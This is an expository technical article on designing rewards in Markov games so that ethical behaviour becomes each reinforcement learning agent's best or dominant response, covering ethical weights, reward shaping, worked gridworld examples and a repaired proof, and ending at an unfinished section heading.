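# Designing Markov games so that ethical behaviour is every learning agent's best response

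## Markov games, moral rewards and best responses

Reinforcement learning trains software agents through reward. An agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many trials comes to favour the actions that earn the most. To make such an agent behave ethically, researchers can change its learning algorithm or its rewards, and they have mostly changed the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) sorted the literature by the component that each paper modified. The largest group, 22 papers, changed the reward function, and the next largest, 8 papers, changed the agent's policy.

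In ethical environment design, a designer sets the rewards of a shared environment so that each agent does best for itself by behaving ethically. The meaning of "does best" is clear for a single agent, but with several agents, one agent's rewards can depend on what the others do. Proving that ethical behaviour is best for each agent therefore requires some terms from game theory.

### The Markov game

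Researchers usually model several agents in one environment as a Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game and trace to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work. The game has a finite set $S$ of states. In each state, every agent $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$ from its own set $A_i$, and these choices form a joint action $a$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$ gives agent $i$'s reward for that step. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the current state. With one agent, the model is a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning, and with one state it is a repeated matrix game, as Garrido-Merchán sets out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026).

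An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ is its rule for acting: the probability that it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. The joint policy $\pi$ collects all the agents' policies, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone's except agent $i$'s. The discounted return measures how well agent $i$ fares from state $s$ onwards:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_{i,t} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

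Here $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps ahead is worth 8.1 now. The superscript on $V$ is the whole joint policy because the value of one agent's policy depends on what the other agents do.

A small example has one state and one step. Two agents pass a pond in which someone is drowning, and each can help or ignore the person. An agent that ignores the person gets a reward of 0. An agent that helps gets −1 if the other agent helps too, and −3 if it helps alone. The first number in each cell is agent 1's reward, and the second is agent 2's.

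| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 helps** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 ignores** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

### Best responses, equilibria and dominance

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. In symbols, $\pi_i$ is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$ if, for every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\rho_i$,

$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i})}(s) \ge V_i^{(\rho_i,\, \pi_{-i})}(s).$$

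A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. A game can have several equilibria, and some can be worse for everyone than others. Garrido-Merchán gives the textbook example of two people who want to spend the evening together, where one prefers opera and the other football. If they go out together, the one who gets their preferred outing receives a reward of 2 and the other receives 1. If they go separately, both receive nothing. Both joint outings are equilibria. There is also a third equilibrium in which each person randomises, and each gets two thirds on average, less than either would get from either joint outing. A proof that ethical behaviour is *an* equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the agents will reach that one.

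Dominance is a stronger property. A policy is dominant if it is a best response whatever the others do, and strictly dominant if it is always strictly better than the alternatives. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, carried this idea over from matrix games to Markov games. They require the inequality above to hold for every joint policy of the other agents, in every state where the two policies under comparison differ. If every agent has a dominant policy, the resulting joint policy is automatically a Nash equilibrium. Their reason for wanting it is practical: an agent with a dominant policy can learn it without modelling anyone else. (They also prove that, under a condition on the game, some moral reward makes ethical behaviour dominant for several agents at once.)

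In the pond game, ignoring is strictly dominant. If the other agent helps, ignoring gives a reward of 0 and helping gives −1. If the other agent ignores, ignoring still gives 0 and helping gives −3. The only equilibrium is therefore for both agents to ignore.

### Why the others' learning matters

Suppose every agent except $i$ stops learning and keeps to a fixed policy. Agent $i$ can then treat the others as part of the environment's randomness. Its chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a_i$ is an average over what the others might do:

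$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The agent's expected rewards average out in the same way, leaving an ordinary Markov decision process. By Garrido-Merchán's proposition, the optimal policies of that one-agent problem are exactly the agent's best responses. Every one-agent algorithm and proof applies.

All the agents usually learn at once, which makes learning harder. If the other agent at the pond helps with probability $q$, the expected reward for helping is $-q - 3(1-q) = 2q - 3$. As the other agent learns, $q$ changes, and this reward can move anywhere between −3 and −1. An agent that averages over its past experience is therefore using rewards from behaviour the other agent has since changed. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a running estimate of what each action in each state is worth. Its usual convergence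 guarantee assumes that the problem doesn't change during learning, so the guarantee doesn't apply here.

The drift does no harm at the pond, because $2q - 3$ is below 0 for every $q$, but it does in the opera game, where $q$ is now the chance that the other person goes to the opera. The opera lover expects $2q$ from the opera and $1 - q$ from the football, so the opera is the better choice only when $q$ is above one third. Dominance is attractive to a designer because a dominant action remains the best response whatever the other agents do.

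### Individual and ethical rewards

The payoffs at the pond are individual rewards, $R_0$, which record only what each agent gains or loses for itself. The table leaves out the drowning person, and sharing the payoffs more fairly between the agents would not account for that person either, since the agents' combined payoff is highest when both walk on. Any moral consideration has to be added as a further reward.

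Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give each agent an ethical reward $R_e = R_N + R_E$. The normative part $R_N$ is never positive and penalises acts that breach a moral requirement, such as taking from a donation box while wealthy. The evaluative part $R_E$ is never negative and rewards praiseworthy acts, such as rescuing someone who is drowning. Both depend only on the state and the agent's own action. No action may earn a penalty and a reward at once, and all agents receive the same ethical reward for the same act.

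The moral reward has two parts because, with a single score, an agent might neglect its duties and make up the loss with good deeds. The 2023 definition rules this out by calling a policy ethical only if it reaches the maximum on each part, given the other agents' behaviour. An ethical policy is best-ethical if no other ethical policy has a higher individual return. The designer wants agents to follow such a policy, putting morality first and then doing their own tasks as well as morality allows. Because agents eventually learn from the sum of the two parts, this safeguard works only where some policy can reach both maxima together.

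For the pond, let helping earn an ethical reward of 1 and ignoring earn 0. The normative part is zero throughout.

Even this trivial choice contains a moral judgement. One rescuer may be enough, yet both agents earn the reward if both jump in. A different designer might have penalised ignoring instead, or paid only the first to act. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, separates this kind of decision from what comes after it. Reward specification turns moral knowledge into the function $R_e$. Ethical embedding then combines $R_e$ with the individual reward into a single reward,

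$$R_0 + w \cdot R_e,$$

where the ethical weight $w$ sets how heavily the moral part counts. If the embedding succeeds, the result is an ethical environment, one in which ethical behaviour pays best.

Nearly all the mathematics concerns embedding. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied $R_e$ and that it contains all the moral knowledge the environment calls for. That is a large assumption, because if $R_e$ is mistaken, a flawless embedding makes the mistaken behaviour earn the most reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) address the neglected question of when a reward-trained agent's behaviour counts as moral at all. They complain that the turn to reinforcement learning has sidelined the philosophical literature, and they look to it for clearer criteria. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably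 incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend environment design from a single moral value to several, but only for one learner.

### What the designer controls

Neither specification nor embedding changes the states, the actions or the transitions, so no reward will lead an agent to help if helping is not already among its options.

The designer also cannot choose the learning algorithm. The 2023 multi-agent paper assumes that each agent selects its own, and it takes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested players, the premise that the designer cannot alter the players' preferences. An agent could put morality first by itself, using a lexicographic algorithm, which ranks its objectives in strict order, but the designer cannot be sure that it will. In the thesis, Rodríguez Soto lists three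 objections to relying on the agent: it would need a more complex algorithm that handles several objectives, it would have to be willing to heed the ethical ones, and the designer controls neither of these in third-party agents. A single combined reward avoids all three, since any ordinary learner can use it.

This position seems right for open systems, but it depends on the agents pursuing the offered reward. An owner who can replace the learning algorithm can perhaps also discard the reward signal. The argument is most convincing when the reward is something an agent needs, such as money or access to a resource.

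### Rewards that change nothing

With only rewards to work with, the designer has to know which additions make a difference, and a large and useful class of them makes none. Programmers often add bonuses to speed up learning, for example paying a robot for each step towards its goal. Such a bonus is potential-based if it equals the discounted change in some function $\Phi_i$ of the state:

$$F_i(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

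Add up these bonuses over a whole run, discounting as usual, and each intermediate term cancels against the next:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi_i(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_i(s_t)\big) = -\Phi_i(s_0)$$

Only the starting state's term remains, provided that $\Phi_i$ is zero at the end of any game that ends. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies and every best response unchanged.

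Suppose that a successful rescue at the pond leads to a state "rescued" before the game ends, and that the designer gives this state a potential of 10 and every other state 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agents gain $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ on arriving in "rescued". They lose 10 on leaving it, which is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ when discounted to the starting point. The gain and loss cancel, so the potential adds nothing to the agents' total discounted reward for the rescue.

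Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established the one-agent result and traced some well-known "bugs" in hand-made bonuses to rewards that lack this form. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used the cancellation above to show that bonuses of this form also preserve the Nash equilibria of a Markov game, however many agents receive them. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result and a converse, that adding transition rewards of any other form may change the equilibria of some game.

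Shaping can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it affects a Q-learner exactly as changing its initial estimates would, and those estimates influence exploration. They tested this on a game in which the first agent's opening move leads either to a safe payoff of 9 or to a state where both agents must pick the same action, for 10 if they match and −10 if they do not. Over 100 repetitions, learners without shaping settled on matching 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised the figure to 100%, and one that favoured mismatching cut it to zero. In the latter case the agents learned to take the safe payoff, because mismatching was still not an equilibrium. Another group did learn to mismatch after receiving plain bonuses for entering certain states, which were never subtracted later. The bonus for mismatching was 30, so its net reward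 of $30 - 10 = 20$ exceeded the 10 for matching.

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, give another condition under which best responses stay the same. If the dynamics are deterministic, an agent's best responses to fixed opponents don't change when its reward is replaced with any other that ranks all possible courses of play in the same order. The guarantee fails when the dynamics involve chance, because the sizes of the rewards then matter as well as their order. For example, a certain reward of 1 is worse than an even chance of 0 or 3 but better than an even chance of 0 or 1.5, although the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases.

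A moral reward, by contrast, has to change which action is best. At the pond it must make helping better than ignoring, which no potential can do. In the original one-step game, a potential adds the same number to all four cells, so ignoring remains dominant however large the number is. The ethical reward differs between two actions in the same state, and the agent keeps it. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players earn 3 each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting, while a lone defector earns 5 and the partner nothing. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán remarks that this may be good engineering but is a different game, and that whoever does it should report a change to the problem rather than a faster way of solving it.

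However, a moral reward that is not potential-based may still be too small to change any best response in the designer's own game. The converse that Lu and colleagues proved concerns only what can happen in some game. Whether the reward is large enough in the designer's game depends on the ethical weight.

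## One learner: the public civility game

With a single learner, if ethical behaviour is possible, there is always an ethical weight large enough to make it the learner's best response. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves this and gives an algorithm for finding the weight. Its worked example is small enough to check by hand.

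### The game and its rewards

Two agents cross a small grid, each heading for its own destination. Garbage blocks the left agent's path. The left agent can throw the garbage aside, possibly at the right agent, or push it all the way to a bin. Only the left agent learns. Because the right agent's behaviour is fixed, the left agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

The individual reward $R_0$ is 20 at the goal and −1 anywhere else, which favours reaching the goal quickly. The normative reward $R_N$ is −10 for throwing the garbage at the other agent, and the evaluative reward $R_E$ is 10 for pushing the garbage into the bin. Both are zero otherwise.

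In the first version of the game, described in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), both agents learned and the garbage was placed at random. An agent that shoved the garbage aside earned 6.38 on average against a civil partner and 5.45 against another shover. A civil agent earned 5.30 and 4.37, so shoving was better by 1.08 either way. The researchers then added a penalty of 10 for hitting the other agent and a reward of 10 for using the bin, values chosen to make civility the better choice even in the worst case. Over 300 repetitions, the share of episodes in which someone got hurt fell from 63% to zero, and the share in which the garbage reached the bin rose from 13% to 100%. The average trip lengthened from 3.68 steps to 4.08. With the penalty alone, nobody got hurt, but the garbage reached the bin only 45% of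 the time.

### Why a large enough weight exists

With one learner, a policy is ethical if it maximises both the normative return $V_N$ and the evaluative return $V_E$. The best-ethical policies, which the 2021 paper calls "ethical-optimal", are the ethical policies with the highest individual return $V_0$.

The theorem covers any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy. For some weight $w > 0$, every policy that maximises the combined reward $R_0 + w(R_N + R_E)$ is best-ethical.

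To see why, write $V_e = V_N + V_E$ and mark the returns of a best-ethical policy with a star. An unethical policy $\rho$ falls short on at least one moral part in some state $s$. It cannot make up the loss on the other part, because the best-ethical policy already has the maximum of both. Its total ethical return from $s$ is therefore strictly lower, and the best-ethical policy beats it there whenever

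$$w > \frac{V_0^{\rho}(s) - V_0^{*}(s)}{V_e^{*}(s) - V_e^{\rho}(s)}.$$

The numerator is what the agent gains for itself by behaving unethically, and the denominator is the ethical return it gives up. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in the same state, so these ratios have a maximum. With any weight above that maximum, every unethical deterministic policy scores worse than an ethical one. Some deterministic policy is always optimal in a finite problem, so the optimal deterministic policies must be ethical. Ethical policies all have the same ethical return, so the optimal ones are those with the highest individual return, which makes them best-ethical. This also holds for randomised policies, because an optimal policy can only randomise among actions that are each optimal.

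This argument depends on finiteness. Suppose an agent could take any amount $x$ between 0 and 1 from a donation box, gaining $\sqrt{x}$ and incurring an ethical penalty of $x$. For any weight $w$ above one half, it would maximise $\sqrt{x} - wx$ by taking $1/(4w^2)$. That amount shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero, so no weight makes the agent leave the box alone.

### The convex hull and the algorithm

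Comparing every deterministic policy is impractical in all but tiny problems, since ten states with three actions each already allow 59,049 policies. Most of them can be ignored, however. Plotted against the weight, each policy's combined return from the starting state is a straight line with intercept $V_0$ and slope $V_e$. A policy whose line is below the upper edge of this plot at every weight is irrelevant, because some other policy always does better. The remaining policies, each optimal for at least one weight, make up the convex hull.

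The algorithm first computes this hull with an adapted form of Convex Hull Value Iteration, which stores sets of value vectors where ordinary value iteration stores single numbers. It then selects the hull policies with the highest ethical return and solves for a weight at which these policies beat all the others. Computing the hull takes nearly all the running time. The designer also needs a model of the environment's transitions, but the agent that later learns in it does not.

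In the civility game the hull contains three policies.

| Policy | $V_0$ | $V_N$ | $V_E$ | Combined return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | $4.67 - 10w$ |
| Norm-abiding: clears the path without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | $2.27$ |
| Ethical: pushes the garbage into the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | $0.59 + 2.4w$ |

The individual returns match trips in which the agent takes three, four or five steps, each with a reward of −1, and then receives a reward of 20, with a discount factor of 0.7. The return for the shortest trip is $-1 - 0.7 - 0.49 + 0.343 \times 20 = 4.67$.

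The unethical and norm-abiding policies tie when $4.67 - 10w = 2.27$, at $w = 0.24$. The norm-abiding and ethical policies tie when $2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w$, at $w = 0.7$. Below 0.24, the agent does best by throwing the garbage at its neighbour. Between 0.24 and 0.7, it does best by sparing the neighbour but not using the bin, and above 0.7, by using the bin. The unethical and ethical policies tie at about 0.33, but this doesn't affect the agent's choice because the norm-abiding policy beats both there. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shortens the last step by using the fact that the smallest sufficient weight depends only on the two hull policies with the highest ethical returns.

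At a weight of exactly 0.7 the agent is indifferent, so the designer has to go slightly higher. The 2021 paper suggests 0.71, where the ethical policy earns 2.294 against 2.27. A learner with imprecise estimates could easily miss this difference of 0.024, which would grow to 0.72 at a weight of 1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues still aim for the smallest weight that works, to keep the environment close to the original. In their 2022 test at 0.71, a Q-learner settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. Rodríguez Soto later obtained a similar result with a simulated survey chatbot, which learned to question people respectfully while still collecting as much information as it could.

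The weight also depends on where the agent might start. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) applies the algorithm to a gridworld where an agent delivers a package across a bridge and may have to rescue people from the water. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the usual starting position. When the agent could start in any state, the required weight rose to 3.56, because an agent one step from its delivery point needs a much stronger incentive to turn back. The figure of 0.7 for the civility game also comes from the starting state alone.

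### When the two moral parts conflict

The theorem assumes that one policy can maximise both the normative and the evaluative return. This assumption fails if the learner must break a norm before it can do something praiseworthy. Suppose the other agent stands in the only passage to the bin, and the learner can get the garbage through only by hitting that agent. The learner gets the highest normative return by keeping the norm and the highest evaluative return by using the bin, but no policy does both. So no policy meets the definition of ethical, and the theorem doesn't apply.

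The algorithm would still pick the policy with the highest ethical sum. Leaving discounting aside, if the bin reward were 15 instead of 10, a large weight would lead the agent to hit its neighbour in order to bin the garbage. If the reward were 5, the agent would leave the garbage. At the game's own values, the penalty of −10 and the bin reward of 10 cancel, so the individual reward determines the choice however large the weight is. Separating duties from good deeds was supposed to prevent this kind of trade-off.

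Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set moral dilemmas aside in 2022. They require that a value's norms do not contradict one another and that forbidden acts earn no praise. Neither requirement excludes the blocked bin, where the forbidden act and the praiseworthy one are separate steps. A designer can test for the problem by maximising $V_N$, $V_E$ and their sum separately. An ethical policy exists only if, in every state, the maximum of the sum equals the maximum of $V_N$ plus the maximum of $V_E$.

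Some apparent dilemmas pass this test. In Dargasz's bridge world, one person may be standing on the bridge while another is drowning beyond it. The agent Dargasz trained with a computed ethical weight waited one step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time. In 1,000 test episodes, it pushed nobody off and completed a rescue in all 874 episodes where one was needed. No policy would have been ethical if the person had drowned during that step.

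### Several moral values

Ranking the moral considerations removes the need for one policy to maximise them all. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer supply several moral values in strict order. The agent's own task enters the list as the value of "achievement", which cannot come first. An ethical policy maximises the top value, then the second value as far as the first allows, and so on down the list. Such a policy exists in every finite problem, so even with the passage blocked, a designer who ranked the norm above the bin would get a definite answer, which is to leave the garbage.

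The existence proof applies the one-value argument repeatedly. For two values, the largest ratio of gain to loss gives a sufficient weight for the higher one. For three, the designer combines the lower two into a single weighted reward, then finds a weight for the top value against that combination. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of values.

The paper's example is a car that ranks safety above comfort and comfort above achievement. Its hull has 14 policies. Pursuing achievement alone gives returns of 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety, while the ethical policy gives 6, 0 and 0. The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. The highest-ranked value can receive the lowest weight because each weight only has to outweigh what the agent could gain by violating that value in this environment. However, these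 weights are not the only minimal ones. The algorithm minimises the ethical policy's combined return, which is 6 whatever the comfort and safety weights are, because the policy's returns for both are zero.

Computing time grows steeply with the number of values. On synthetic grids with seven cells per dimension, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues needed about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly 5 hours for seven. Changing the ranking takes little extra computation because the hull stays the same. Obtaining a ranking may be harder, because it has to be strict, whereas bioethicists, for example, start from the position that their main principles are equally important.

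### Objections to weighted sums

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) disputed that a moral objective should be a single sum. They argued that maximising one expected utility handles conflicting objectives poorly, and proposed keeping the utilities as a vector and choosing actions by a non-linear rule. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same case and adds that designers often specify rewards wrongly, which no ethical weight can repair.

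One of the 2018 objections is that the relative scale of the rewards heavily influences what the agent learns. This is a serious problem when the weight is guessed, but a computed weight adjusts to the scale. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reduced the moral rewards from 10 to 1 in 2022, the final threshold rose from 0.7 to 7, and the ethical policy still won above it. However, the computation holds only for the environment the designer modelled. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell into the water, an agent trained for the old layout completed 61 rescues in 791 episodes that called for one. Adapting the agent would have required computing a new weight and retraining the whole agent.

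A weighted sum also cannot reach every policy, because changing the weights yields only policies on the convex hull, as Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) point out in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. A hypothetical fourth policy in the civility game, with an individual return of 1.2 and an ethical return of 1, would beat the norm-abiding policy only at weights above 1.07 and the ethical policy only at weights below about 0.44. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a designer who thought this policy the best compromise could not obtain it by changing the weights. This limitation does not affect the theorem, because the best-ethical policy is always on the hull, at the end with the highest ethical return.

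That end of the hull may not be the right target. In another of Dargasz's scenarios, a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and a small detour would let the agent deliver its package on the way to the rescue. The agent trained with the ethical weight goes straight to the person. Dargasz thinks the detour is probably permissible and that the strict priority of morality is open to debate. Discounting makes the priority even stricter. In the civility game, the bin reward is worth 2.4 at the start and a one-step delay would reduce it to 1.68, so an agent that tidied up slightly late would count as unethical.

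### Averages and single episodes

Returns are averages, and an average can hide a few very bad episodes among many good ones. Singh and colleagues showed this in Craftax, a survival game where they penalised agents for killing harmless creatures. They compared a weighted-sum agent with one whose game score counted only while it stayed within a limit of one kill per episode. The two had similar average scores, 35.3 and 34.2. But the weighted-sum agent killed more than once in 13.8% of episodes, compared with 0.4% for the other agent, and averaged 2.20 kills in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 1.04. On a plot of average score against average violations, all the methods in the study lay along the same curve.

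The weighted-sum agent in that comparison had an ethical weight of only 0.1, so some killing still increased its total reward. The theorem concerns weights large enough to prevent this. Because $R_N$ is never positive, good conduct in one episode cannot offset a violation in another, and the average normative return can be zero only if every episode's return is zero, leaving aside events of probability zero. So if some policy avoids violations altogether, any policy that maximises the normative return also avoids them in every episode, with the same exception. The Craftax results are consistent with this. At their strictest settings, the weighted-sum and per-episode agents both brought violations close to zero and scored about 31, compared with 37 for an unconstrained agent.

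The reply no longer works when some violations are unavoidable. One violation in every episode and ten violations in every tenth episode give the same average, so both count equally under the theorem, although a designer may prefer one. The evaluative return has the same weakness, since two rescues in one episode offset having none in the next. Learners also only approximate the optimal policy. Craftax agents trained with a plain penalty of 10 per kill still killed a harmless creature in about 1% of episodes.

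## Several learners: when ethical behaviour can be made dominant

For one learner, the required weight comes from the ratio of what the agent gains for itself by behaving unethically to the ethical return it gives up. With several learners, this ratio can depend on what the other agents do. At the pond, ignoring saves an agent 1 if the other helps and 3 if the other ignores, while the ethical loss is 1 either way. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues looked for a single weight that works whatever the others do, and gave a condition under which one exists. Their method for computing the weight needs a further assumption, and can return too small a weight when that assumption fails.

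### From ethical to best-ethically-dominant policies

The method starts with an ethical multi-objective Markov game, which keeps individual and ethical rewards separate. Under the paper's equal-treatment condition, the same act earns every agent the same ethical reward, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also give all agents the same ethical weight. They think it unfair to reward some agents more than others for behaving well, although they note that their method would work with different weights. Agents treated equally may still sacrifice different amounts. If helping alone lost one agent 3 units of individual reward and another 10, both would receive the same ethical reward, and the designer would have to base the weight on the agent that lost more.

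Whether a policy is ethical or best-ethical depends on how the others behave, so a policy that is ethical alongside one partner may not be ethical alongside another. To remove this dependence, the 2023 paper defines two stronger properties. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ is ethically dominant if, for every alternative $\rho_i$ and every joint policy $\rho_{-i}$ of the other agents,

$$V_N^{(\pi_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s) \ge V_N^{(\rho_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s) \quad\text{and}\quad V_E^{(\pi_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s) \ge V_E^{(\rho_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s)$$

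in every state $s$ where $\pi_i$ and $\rho_i$ differ. It is best-ethically-dominant if, in addition,

$$V_0^{(\pi_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s) \ge V_0^{(\rho_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s)$$

whenever $\rho_i$ is itself ethical with respect to $\rho_{-i}$. If every agent has such a policy, together they form a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. The equilibrium is strict if the inequality for $V_0$ is always strict.

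At the pond, helping has an ethical return of 1 and ignoring has 0, whatever the other agent does. Helping is therefore ethically dominant, and since it is the only ethical policy, it is also best-ethically-dominant. But ignoring is still strictly dominant in individual rewards, so the ethical weight has to be large enough to make helping dominant instead.

A game can have ethically dominant policies without having a best-ethically-dominant one. Suppose an agent can help with either a rope or a boat and gets the same moral reward for both, but each tool takes less effort to use when the other agent has chosen it too. Both ways of helping are ethically dominant, but which one takes less effort depends on the other agent's choice. A large weight on the moral reward would make every best response some form of helping, but neither tool would be dominant.

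### Dominance or equilibrium

The same research group has defined success in three ways. *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2022), a workshop paper, requires every Nash equilibrium of the weighted game to be best-ethical. The 2023 paper requires at least one dominant equilibrium to be best-ethical. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) requires only that at least one Nash equilibrium be best-ethical, although its stated goal is an environment where the intended behaviour is the only optimal one.

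These definitions require different weights at the pond. With weight $w$, helping yields $w - 1$ if the other agent helps and $w - 3$ if it doesn't, and ignoring yields 0. A weight of 1 is enough to make helping a best response to helping, which satisfies the 2025 definition. Helping becomes dominant at a weight of 3. At exactly 3, an agent is indifferent between helping and ignoring when the other agent ignores. Both agents ignoring is therefore still an equilibrium, so the 2022 definition requires a weight above 3.

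When $w$ is between 1 and 3, the pond has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both agents help and one where both ignore. At $w = 1.5$ the rewards are as follows.

| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 helps** | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.5, 0 |
| **Agent 1 ignores** | 0, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer helping together to ignoring together, but an agent that helps alone loses 1.5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the other agent helps with probability $q$, helping has an expected reward of $2q - 3 + w$, so it is a best response only when $q$ is at least $(3 - w)/2$, which is 0.75 at $w = 1.5$.

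Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, introduced $p$-dominance, a measure that fits this case. An equilibrium is $p$-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player expects the others to play their parts with probability at least $p$. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-dominant, and a dominant equilibrium is 0-dominant. Shin and colleagues proved that when players lack common knowledge of the game, an equilibrium is the unique outcome if it is $p$-dominant for some $p$ below a threshold that depends on the players' information.

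| Ethical weight | Lowest $p$ for which both helping is $p$-dominant | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.995 | Both help, or both ignore |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | Both help, or both ignore |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both help, or both ignore |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | Both help, or both ignore |
| Above 3 | 0 | Both help |

The table shows why a designer would want ethical behaviour to be dominant. Under the 2025 definition, a weight of 1.01 is enough to make the pond an ethical environment, but an agent should help there only if it is almost certain that its partner will too. With a weight above 3, the agent should help whatever it expects its partner to do. This matters when the designer cannot choose the agents' learning algorithms, because it is then hard to predict what each agent will come to expect of the others.

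Dominance requires more moral reward, however. If both agents help, a weight of 3 gives them three times as much moral reward as a weight of 1. Giving extra reward only to a lone helper would avoid most of this increase, but the designer can't do that here because the ethical reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper shows that if a finite game has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, then some weight $w > 0$ makes it a dominant equilibrium of the game with rewards $R_0 + w(R_N + R_E)$.

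The published proof has a gap. By Proposition 1, there is a weight at which every dominant policy of the weighted game is ethically dominant in the original game. To show this, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take a dominant policy that isn't ethically dominant and raise the weight until an ethical policy beats it somewhere. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so some weight eliminates all such policies. Proposition 2 extends the result to best-ethically-dominant policies. The proof then concludes that at least one best-ethically-dominant policy is dominant.

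This conclusion doesn't follow, because both propositions describe dominant policies without showing that any exist. At the pond with $w = 2$, no policy is dominant, because helping is better if the other agent helps and ignoring is better if the other ignores. Proposition 1 is true at this weight only because there is no dominant policy that could violate it. A sentence in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' workshop version points to the missing step. A best-ethically-dominant policy is best-ethical against any behaviour of the others, so a large enough weight makes it a best response to any behaviour.

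A direct argument fills the gap. Let $\pi_i$ be agent $i$'s best-ethically-dominant policy, and write $V_e = V_N + V_E$. Take any deterministic deviation $\rho_i$, any deterministic joint policy $\rho_{-i}$ of the others and any state $s$. If the deviation gives up some ethical return, $\pi_i$ is at least as good whenever

$$w \ge \frac{V_0^{(\rho_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s) - V_0^{(\pi_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s)}{V_e^{(\pi_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s) - V_e^{(\rho_i,\, \rho_{-i})}(s)}.$$

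If the deviation gives up no ethical return, it cannot have a higher individual return either, because $\pi_i$ is best-ethically-dominant, so any weight is large enough. A finite game has finitely many combinations of $\rho_i$, $\rho_{-i}$ and $s$, so the ratios have a maximum. Any positive weight at least as large as every agent's maximum makes the whole equilibrium dominant. At the pond the ratios are $1/1$ and $3/1$, which gives the weight of 3 found above.

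The argument is the same as for one learner, except that the others' behaviour also varies. Above the maximum, every policy that falls short ethically scores strictly worse than $\pi_i$, so no equilibrium in deterministic policies can contain unethical behaviour. The 2022 requirement is therefore also met for deterministic policies.

### When the others randomise

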